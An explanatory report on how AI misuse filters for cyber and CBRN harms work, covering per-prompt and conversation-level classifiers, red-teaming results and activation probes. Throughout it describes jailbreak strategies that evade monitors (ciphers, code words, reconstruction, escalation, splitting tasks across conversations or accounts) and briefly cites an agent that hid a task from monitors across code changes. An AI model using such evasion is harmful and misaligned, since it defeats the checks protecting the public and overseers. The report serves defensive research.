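# Conversation-level probes and per-prompt filters for blocking cyber and CBRN misuse of AI models

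## What misuse filters inspect, and when

Companies that offer large language models to the public run automatic monitors, or misuse filters, alongside them. A misuse filter reads some part of the traffic between a user and a model, estimates how likely the text is to help someone do serious harm, and blocks the reply or alerts staff if the estimate is too high. These harms include CBRN misuse, which is using a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyber misuse, which is using it to help attack computer systems, such as by writing ransomware or breaking into a hospital's network. Much of the knowledge involved is dual use. For example, toxicologists need some of the same knowledge as poisoners, and security engineers have to understand the attacks they defend against. A filter therefore has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones that look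 similar, and how well it can do so depends first of all on how much of the traffic it reads.

### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests. That training often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded or arranged to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a test of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model on its own blocked 14% of them. The researchers had first removed every attempt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so the 14% does not show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

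The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers, being unable to check them, and detailed help with nearly all of the many steps. A trick that works on one question and fails on the next would be of little use, whereas a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

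Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the same work, describes the capability threshold the company had in mind as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

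Monitors can fail. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

### From one message to many requests

A harmless example shows how what a monitor can catch depends on how much text it reads. Suppose a company builds a kitchen assistant on a language model and adds a monitor whose only job is to catch advice that would put nuts in front of a guest with a nut allergy. A user asks for a menu for six people, one of whom is allergic to nuts. The model suggests soup and a lemon cake. She asks for the cake recipe and gets it, then writes that she has run out of flour and asks what she can use instead. The model replies that ground almonds work well.

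| What the monitor reads | Earliest moment it can act on the problem | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| The latest message | Before the reply | A question about replacing flour |
| The whole input | Before the reply | An allergy and a question about flour, but no advice yet |
| The reply alone | During the reply | An ordinary baking tip |
| The exchange (latest message and reply) | During the reply | A sensible answer to the question |
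| The conversation (every turn and the reply) | During the reply | Nuts recommended for a guest who cannot eat them |
| Many requests by one user | Usually afterwards | The same mistake, even if she mentioned the allergy only in another conversation last week |

Nobody in this example hides anything, but the relevant facts are in different turns. Reading the whole input connects the allergy to the flour question before the model replies. It can't establish whether the reply will be safe, though, because a reply suggesting rice flour would have been, so a check on the input has to judge a request by what it might lead to.

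The distinction between an exchange and a conversation is less clear in practice than in the table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "exchange classifier" for a monitor that judges the reply in its full conversational context. When its input includes the earlier turns, an exchange classifier monitors the whole conversation and would catch the almond example.

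A monitor that acts before the model generates a reply can block the reply entirely or take the milder step of steering it. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that sets the model's role) when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce malware.

Blocking a reply during generation requires streaming classification, in which the monitor scores the reply as the model writes it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a blocked reply breaks off, possibly after some words have already appeared, and the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". Harmful text could therefore reach the user before the monitor reacts. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took replies to about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut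 each blocked reply at the token where the score first crossed the limit. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the part that a user would already have read was harmful. The software that stops the reply matters as well as the classifier. In an earlier test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had flagged a reply, which made one attack look like a universal jailbreak when it was not.

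A monitor that runs after a reply has been sent cannot block it, but can compare far more material. Anthropic says it uses hierarchical summarization, which summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. The company uses it to look for harmful cyber activity, among other things, because some conduct appears to break the rules only when viewed in aggregate. The available responses, such as warning the user or closing the account, are slower. Monitoring across requests also requires stored data, which raises privacy questions.

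### Two meanings of "per-prompt"

Most software reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The way these interfaces work makes the word "prompt" ambiguous. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. In the kitchen example, the third request would contain five messages, including the one about the allergy. A filter that checks "each prompt" might therefore check only the sentence about flour, or it might check all five messages.

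Requests do not always contain the conversation history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes an option to send the identifier of the previous response, which lets the server supply the earlier turns. OpenAI still counts the earlier input as input and charges for it. Anthropic has a similar feature, message threads, in beta. With either feature, a short request can give the model a long context, so the size of the request does not show how much text a monitor could read.

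From here on, "per-prompt filter" means a monitor that judges only the newest message, not the earlier turns or the reply. "Input" means everything the model receives before it starts its reply.

The input can be much longer than the newest message. In a sample of 1,000 prompt-and-reply pairs from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600. Few people type that much, so earlier turns and pasted documents probably make up most of the input.

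The client also chooses what history to include in a request. Anthropic's interface lets developers write earlier assistant messages, so a monitor may check turns that the model never produced. If a user starts a new conversation, the old turns are no longer included, and only cross-request monitoring can connect the two conversations. If a turn that caused a refusal stays in the history, however, the guide to streaming refusals says that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases it, as one would expect if the check covers the whole context.

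### Scores, thresholds and errors

Language models handle text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, known as activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes these as intermediate results that the model normally uses and then discards. A monitor can be a second language model that reads the tokens, or a probe, which is a small classifier that works from the first model's activations.

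Whichever it is, the monitor produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the cut-off score for flagging a case. The threshold affects both the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases that it misses. The table below uses invented figures for a monitor that scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests between 0 and 1.

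| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 35 of 100 | 35% |

Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless users but lets more harmful requests through. To reduce both errors, the developer needs a better classifier or one that reads more of the relevant text.

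Real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests than this table does. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, the same monitor at a threshold of 0.5 would catch 90 of them and flag about 20,000 harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, developers often report the refusal rate on production traffic, the share of all real requests that the system blocks, as a rough stand-in for the false positive rate. They also tend to set a limit on false alarms first and then measure how much protection the system gives within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit was a rise of at most half a percentage point in the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

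### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Later work on misuse monitors has used the system built by Sharma and colleagues as a reference point. An input classifier judged what went into the model, and an output classifier judged the reply alone, token by token, and could stop it midway. The researchers instructed the input classifier to check whether any turn of the dialogue so far, from the user or the model, contained or requested harmful information, so it was not a per-prompt filter.

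Both classifiers were language models that the team had fine-tuned on synthetic data. The team started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled agents. The permitted part includes school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking, and harmful topics outside the classifier's remit, such as ransomware and power-grid hacking, so that this classifier would learn to leave cyber misuse to other safeguards. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies for every category. The team expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Adding the data written from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned from it where the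 boundary lay.

The output classifier had to classify each reply before it was complete, so the researchers trained it to predict, from each opening stretch of a reply, whether the full reply would be harmful. Early in training, every token's own score counted. The weight then moved gradually to the highest score so far, to match how the system works in use, where a stopped reply stays stopped. Framing classification as text completion was slightly more accurate, and the researchers used that design for the input classifier, but they scored each token in the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

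An early prototype was tested in a bug bounty, a contest with prizes for breaking it. An estimated 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on ten forbidden CBRN questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for any company to deploy. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. Its widely cited refusal rate is 0.38%, with a computational overhead of about 23%.

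The 0.38% is an increase, in percentage points, over the model's refusal rate without classifiers. The researchers measured it on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic said in its announcement that the difference was not statistically significant. The figure is also an average over all subjects, and the classifiers interfered much more with chemistry. They blocked a further 3.4% of requests in everyday conversations about chemistry and flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

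The 23.7% overhead in the original paper is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the tokens each classifier would process in the 1,000 sampled pairs and multiplied them by Anthropic's list prices, assuming the output classifier would run once over each finished reply. Because the average input was about 32 times as long as the average reply and both classifiers were the same size, nearly all of the extra cost came from processing the input.

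In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants succeeded on all eight, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included using ciphers and replacing telling words with innocent ones. Both methods exploit an output classifier that checks the reply without the request. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier.

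## Misuse that a single message does not show

The ciphers and harmless replacement words that succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 contest are among the methods that keep the harm out of any single message. Researchers describe four main classes of these methods: reconstruction, output obfuscation, gradual escalation and decomposition. Each leaves evidence in a different part of the traffic.

### Four classes of hidden misuse

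In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a harmful request into fragments, scatters them through a longer, harmless text and asks the model to reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a question spread across the functions of a computer program. All the fragments may arrive in one message, but a per-prompt filter can miss the question because it never appears there in plain form. The model usually has to reassemble the question to answer it. The researchers found that these attacks often became detectable once the reply had begun, because the reassembled text resembled ciphers that the classifier had already learned to block.

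Output obfuscation disguises the model's reply. Some disguises, such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, can be decoded from the reply alone, but others depend on a key that appears only in the input. Anthropic reports that attackers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which makes a reply about chemistry look like one about cooking.

In gradual escalation, a user starts on an innocent topic and moves towards a harmful one in small steps. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a detector on examples in which the escalation took 6 to 34 turns. They note that it is hard to say where the harmful part begins. The final message may be short and refer back to earlier turns, so it can look harmless by itself. Their data also include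 users who keep rephrasing a request after the model refuses it. The earlier refusals are then useful evidence that is missing from the latest message.

Decomposition divides a harmful task into steps that each have an ordinary use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as splitting a harmful goal into sub-requests that achieve the goal together, although none of them does so individually. If *h* is the harmful goal and *m*ₜ is the latest message, the attacker wants a situation in which

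P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0, although P(*h* | *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ) is close to 1.

The latest message gives almost no sign of the user's goal, while the full history makes it nearly certain. Under gradual escalation the requests eventually become harmful, but a user who decomposes the task can reach the goal without ever making a harmful request.

The kitchen assistant from the previous section, whose monitor must keep nuts away from an allergic guest, provides a harmless example of each class.

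| Class | Kitchen version | Smallest unit that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The user hides the syllables of "almond" in a shopping list and asks for a cake made with the hidden word | The exchange, or the conversation if the syllables arrive over several turns |
| Output obfuscation | The user says that "flour" will mean ground almonds, and the recipe lists only flour | The exchange, or the conversation if they agreed on the code earlier |
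| Gradual escalation | The user moves from plain sponge to moister cakes to marzipan | The conversation |
| Decomposition | The user asks how to make almond paste, then for a cake filled with "the paste in the fridge", then for help serving it to the guest | The conversation, or many requests if each step has its own conversation |

### Anthropic's test of the exchange classifier

Anthropic developed the exchange classifier in response to reconstruction and output obfuscation. It first evaluates the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it. The system reuses its earlier computation on the prompt, which keeps the compute needed for these repeated checks manageable. Cunningham and colleagues did no special training for this classifier, instead applying their input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to the reply as well as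 the prompt.

They compared it with separate input and output classifiers by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants received eight target questions about CBRN weapons and tried to find one strategy that worked on all of them. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. For grading, language models listed key points for each question, based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

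| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
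| Refusal rate on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query and refused less production traffic, but the vulnerability counts are small. It received 24.5% of the queries, so if the two systems had been equally vulnerable, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities would be expected among its queries. Chance alone would then produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time (conditional binomial test, one-sided p of about 0.25). The test also treats the discoveries as independent, but red-teamers often build on their own earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The discovery times are even weaker evidence, because participants reported their own hours and the figure of 100 comes from a single attack.

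Two later systems in the same paper also judged the exchange and had similar or lower rates, with 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and 1 in 198,000. Together, the three systems had 8 in 993,000 against 13 in 695,000, and the same test gives a p of about 0.045. This is somewhat better evidence, but the later systems also used newer classifiers, and before testing them Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

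The comparison is also uncertain because the two systems protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this probably made little difference, because the 2025 research had found that the robustness of the whole system depended mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by putting both systems on the same model. Claude Opus 4 might refuse more attacks by itself, which would make the exchange classifier look better than it is, or it might be better at following requests in complicated disguises, which would make the classifier look worse.

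The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the one the older system used to read replies, which is why it needed 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the larger classifier and not to the added context.

The red-teaming results are consistent with a large benefit from context, but they do not establish its size. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it reads both sides of the conversation, so it can interpret a code that the reply alone does not explain.

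### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request or a reply gives the model extra work, which can make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked normally. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four options, so the lower score is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

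An attack that gets past the monitor but ruins the answers gives little help to a non-expert who cannot check them. However, one of the two attacks degraded the answers less than the other, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that attackers could probably find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither attack used a code that can be understood only from the input, so the effect of that kind of disguise on the answers remains unmeasured. Decomposition may avoid the degradation altogether, because the model receives each step in plain language.

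### One monitor, with and without the conversation

Anthropic's comparison changed several things at once. An ablation measures the value of context more cleanly because it changes one component and holds the rest constant. Two studies from 2026 each include an ablation that tested the same monitor on a single message and then on the accumulated conversation.

Pramod and colleagues studied agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or web search. They started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of user requests that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Each harmful sequence splits a task into 3 to 13 requests (median 7). Gemma 4, an open model, wrote the agent's side of the conversation and simulated the output of the tools. Language models then acted as monitors and scored how suspicious each step was, from 1 to 10. The results below are for Gemma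 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor read | What it rated | AUC | Harmful tasks caught | First flag within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
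| The user's messages and tool output so far | The probability of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful task a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The column for tasks caught uses thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless tasks.

In the ablation shown in the top two rows, the model and the question stayed the same, and adding the earlier conversation cut the share of missed tasks from 21.6% to 5.7%. The bottom row, which leaves out the agent's replies, suggests that the user's messages and the tools' output already contained most of the evidence. Both whole-conversation designs kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a monitor of only 2 billion parameters.

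The ablation is limited evidence about deployed filters. Its single message was the agent's, not the user's, so it did not quite test a per-prompt filter. A monitor that blocked one harmless task in ten would also be unusable on live traffic. Anthropic set its exchange classifier to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the gain from context could be larger or smaller at such a low refusal rate. Pramod and colleagues also say that their benchmark does not measure robustness against someone deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

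The last column measures timing. The harm window runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one phishing example of 72 messages, the window starts at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and ends at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Stopping a task at that point prevents the harm, but relies on a guess about what the agent will do later.

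The monitors also often flagged refusals. The researchers made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors instructed to rate the agent's action still flagged between 28% and 48% of these. Reading the whole conversation lets a monitor detect the user's intent, but can also lead it to flag exchanges in which the model gave no help.

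The other ablation, from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026), concerns ciphers. It used 896 conversations in which users define replacement words and spread their instructions over several turns. The detector converts text into a vector and checks whether it is closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples. It received only the user's turns, and one flagged turn was enough to block the conversation.

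Given only the current turn, the detector missed 6.34% of the harmful conversations (36) and flagged 51.22% of the harmless ones (168). Given all the user's turns so far, it missed 4.23% (24) and flagged 21.95% (72). The main benefit of context here was fewer false alarms. About half of the harmless conversations contained harmful or toxic words but had innocent goals, and the earlier turns may have made those goals easier to recognise.

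The benefit depended on the detector. Qiu and Li also tested an ordinary classifier on the same vectors, and it flagged every conversation, harmful or not, with and without the history. When it received each complete request as a single prompt, it missed only 1.23% of the harmful ones and flagged 10.67% of the harmless ones. They had chosen its threshold using complete prompts, which was probably wrong for conversations still in progress. A developer who extends a single-message filter to whole conversations may therefore have to recalibrate it.

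### Detectors built for whole conversations

Neither ablation tested gradual escalation. The detector by Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler covers it, along with decomposition and several other tactics. A small language model first turns each message into a summary vector. A second network then compares the summaries in order and can look back at individual words for more detail. This avoids the computation required to process the whole conversation as one long text.

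The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, which the team used as a general-purpose judge, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours Zscaler's system because the company assembled the test and trained its detector on many of the same tactics.

When the researchers replaced the second network with an average of the message summaries, the detector caught only 75.6% of the jailbreaks, and false alarms rose to 4.6%. Both versions had access to every turn the detector keeps, so the difference came from how they combined the turns. An average treats all messages alike and loses their order, which is a serious loss when misuse shows up as a gradual change of direction.

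In the same study, reading more of the conversation barely helped a model without suitable training. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, caught 36.2% of jailbreaks when it read only the last four turns and 37.0% when it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. The false positive rates were almost the same. The instructions also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the additional turns.

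Research on agents that may themselves be trying to cause harm supports the same conclusion. Pramod and colleagues cite Hills and colleagues, who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Pramod and colleagues also cite Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often did better with less information.

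Zscaler's detector also keeps only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens from each, for a maximum of 6,144 tokens. The average input in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic was about three times that length. The detector could therefore miss a fragment deep inside a pasted document, or a code agreed on at the start of a very long conversation. A later section covers the problems that long conversations cause for probes.

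### Steps in separate conversations

Even a perfect conversation-level monitor can miss a harmful task that a user splits across several conversations. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this kind of splitting in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records, and had a language model split each into an average of six steps. They gave the steps to an agent one at a time and cleared the conversation history after each. Only changes to the agent's working environment, such as saved files, carried over.

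Six of the seven agents, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the tasks came in steps, the same agents refused at any point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them, and the share they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Failures on the divided tasks usually came from mistakes rather than refusals.

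The researchers also gave the individual steps to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. These labelled about 97% of the steps harmless, partly because the researchers had tried to make every step look innocent. They did not test a conversation-level monitor. With the history cleared, such a monitor would receive one step per conversation and have little advantage over a per-prompt filter.

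*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with questions about biology. In its scenario, the attacker runs a weak model without safeguards on a private computer. The weak model divides a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, sends those to a stronger, guarded model, and combines the answers. The researchers measure the benefit as uplift, the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the success rate with the weak model alone.

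When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Decomposition, in which a weak model divides each question into smaller ones, raised it to 45.3%, or 50.6% after the researchers trained the weak model to divide questions better. Decomposition was most useful against the models that refused direct requests most reliably, and it lost its advantage over jailbreaks against less guarded models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the best jailbreaks reached 88.7% and decomposition at most 82.0%. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, and 50 questions is a small sample.

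Attackers have already spread a cyberattack over many interactions with an AI model. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers divided the work into phases and smaller tasks and ran them through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

A provider needs cross-request monitoring to connect such steps. Brown and colleagues propose a stateful defence, which keeps a record of each user's past queries and replies and blocks the user if the record as a whole points to misuse. This works only if the steps come from one identifiable user. Kothamasu and colleagues note that an attacker can spread the steps over several accounts, or over models from different companies, in which case no single provider has the full record.

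Agents that delegate work raise a similar problem. One agent may divide a task among several others, and a monitor that checks each of those separately covers only single steps. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent that gives out the work, because its conversation contains every request. The provider can do this only if it runs that agent. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues studied, the model that divides the task runs on the attacker's own computer, and the provider receives only the harmless-looking questions.

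## How a probe scores a conversation while the reply is being written

A separate model, such as Anthropic's first exchange classifier, needs a lot of computation to judge each new piece of a reply against the whole conversation. The model writing the reply has already processed every earlier turn, and its activations hold the results. A probe uses these results by computing one weighted sum of the activations per token.

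Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study neural networks. They fitted a simple classifier to each layer of a network and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. Researchers later used the same method to monitor models. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the exchange classifier, also describes in detail how to build a probe for a misuse filter. The main formulas below come from that paper.

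### From a token to a score

A probe can read the activations of every token in the conversation, whether the user or the model wrote it. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 62 layers, and *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) reports that each layer's vector contains 5,376 numbers. A probe that reads every layer joins these vectors end to end, which gives 333,312 numbers per token.

The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and then adds a constant. If *ψ*ₜ stands for the joined activations at token *t*, *W* for the weights and *b* for the constant, the score is

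*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. A score of this kind, called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ))

A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 0.5 becomes 62%, −4 becomes 1.8% and 6 becomes 99.8%.

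### Why one token can reflect the whole conversation

The probe computes each score from the activations at a single token, but the score can depend on something the user wrote many turns earlier. Attention, a part of each layer, brings information from earlier tokens into the activations at the current one. After many layers, the activations at a token in the reply can contain information from any earlier turn.

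In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out, each token's vector therefore depends only on the text up to that token, so a probe can produce a new score at every token without processing the conversation again. How far back attention reaches varies between layers. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers cover only the latest 1,024 tokens, and the sixth can cover the whole context.

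When the kitchen assistant suggests ground almonds for a cake that a guest with a nut allergy will eat, the activations at the word "almonds" can differ from those in a conversation where nobody has an allergy. If the model has connected the almonds with the guest, the probe can learn weights that respond to the connection.

The probe can't make that connection by itself. A linear classifier working from the words alone would add points for "allergy" and points for "almonds", but it couldn't score the pair higher than the sum of the two. The model's layers have to combine the facts first. If the layers no longer represent the allergy, which may be why the model suggested almonds, the probe may have nothing to detect.

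This limitation probably matters less for deliberate misuse. When a user gets a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", the model has to keep track of the real substances in order to give a correct answer, so its activations should contain some sign of them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its probe still reached an AUROC of 0.9885 after cipher-tuning, without retraining. (AUROC is another name for the AUC used in the previous section.)

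### From scores to a decision

A probe that stopped the reply at the first high score would raise many false alarms. Single alarming words can produce high scores in harmless text, and *Segment-Level Coherence* identifies this as a common failure of streaming probes that rely on the highest-scoring token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore average the scores of neighbouring tokens. During training they use a sliding-window mean over the latest 16 tokens:

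*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

When the system is running, they use an exponential moving average instead:

*e*ₜ = *α* · *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) · *e*ₜ₋₁

Here *α* is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much the newest score counts. The moving average is more convenient because the system stores only one number between tokens, while the sliding window requires the previous 16 scores. The researchers did not try the moving average in training because the sliding window worked well and was easy to implement.

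The paper does not give the value of *α*. The example below uses 1/8, which makes the average age of a score in the moving average 7 tokens, close to the 7.5 tokens in the 16-token training window. The average starts at 0, and the reply stops when the average becomes positive, meaning a probability above 50%.

| Token | Scores with one spike | Moving average | Scores that stay high | Moving average |
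|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −0.50 | −4 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −4 | −0.94 | −4 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.07 | 6 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −4 | −0.56 | 6 | 0.69 |
| 5 | – | – | 6 | 1.35 |

In the first sequence, the third token by itself looks almost certainly harmful, but the average never becomes positive, so the reply continues. In the second, the average becomes positive at the fourth token, and the system would stop the reply before the model writes the fifth.

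This result depends on the starting value, and a real conversation will usually have been running for some time. After a long harmless stretch, the average would be near −4, and it would take four tokens in a row with a score of 6 to make it positive. With the 16-token window, it would take seven. Smoothing therefore delays detection slightly, so a few more harmful tokens may reach the user.

Some systems use a running score that can never fall. *TRACE* (2026) uses a cumulative risk and compares it with Kelp, a detector that keeps the highest probability so far. The exponential average can fall, but in a streaming filter a fall after it crosses the threshold makes no difference, because the filter has already stopped the reply.

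The threshold must also be set carefully, because every token gives the probe another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose that each token in a harmless reply had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold. If the tokens were independent, a reply of 600 tokens, about the average in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic, would have a nearly 6% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring scores are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but the error rate per reply can still be much higher than the rate per token. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) therefore chooses the threshold from the highest scores that each safe reply reaches. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues likewise set theirs by the share of whole conversations refused.

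### Earlier probes for finished text

In an earlier Anthropic study, several of the same researchers tested probes on prompts only (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless.

The simplest version averaged the activations over the whole prompt and computed one score. It performed worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which used about 0.6% of the main model's compute, probably because the harmful part of a long prompt may be only a small fraction of the text, so averaging dilutes it. The researchers kept the same training method but scored each token separately, applied an exponential moving average with *α* = 0.5, and used the highest value the average reached.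 This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute.

That early version reacted much faster than the one in the worked example. It averaged probabilities instead of logits and gave half the weight to the newest token, so a single token with a probability near 1 could raise the average from 0 to about 0.5.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect high-stakes interactions, a broader category than misuse. They called an interaction high-stakes if the context suggested that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as when someone asks for medical advice. The probes read the 31st of 80 layers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained them on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and real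 conversations with chatbots.

They also compared six ways of reducing the scores for all the tokens to a single score. The choice makes a large difference, as the spike from the worked example shows:

| Method | What it does | Result for −4, −4, 6, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all the scores | −1.5 |
| Last token | Uses only the final score | −4 |
| Maximum | Uses the highest score | 6 |
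| Maximum of rolling means | Averages short stretches and uses the highest average (here over 2 tokens; the study used 40) | 1 |
| Softmax | Averages all the scores but gives high ones more weight (here with the study's temperature of 5) | 3.1 |
| Attention | Averages with separately learned weights for which tokens matter | Depends on those weights |

The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best overall, probably because judging the stakes often requires the whole text. In one example, the attention probe scored the word "jammer" as high-stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the message as low-stakes.

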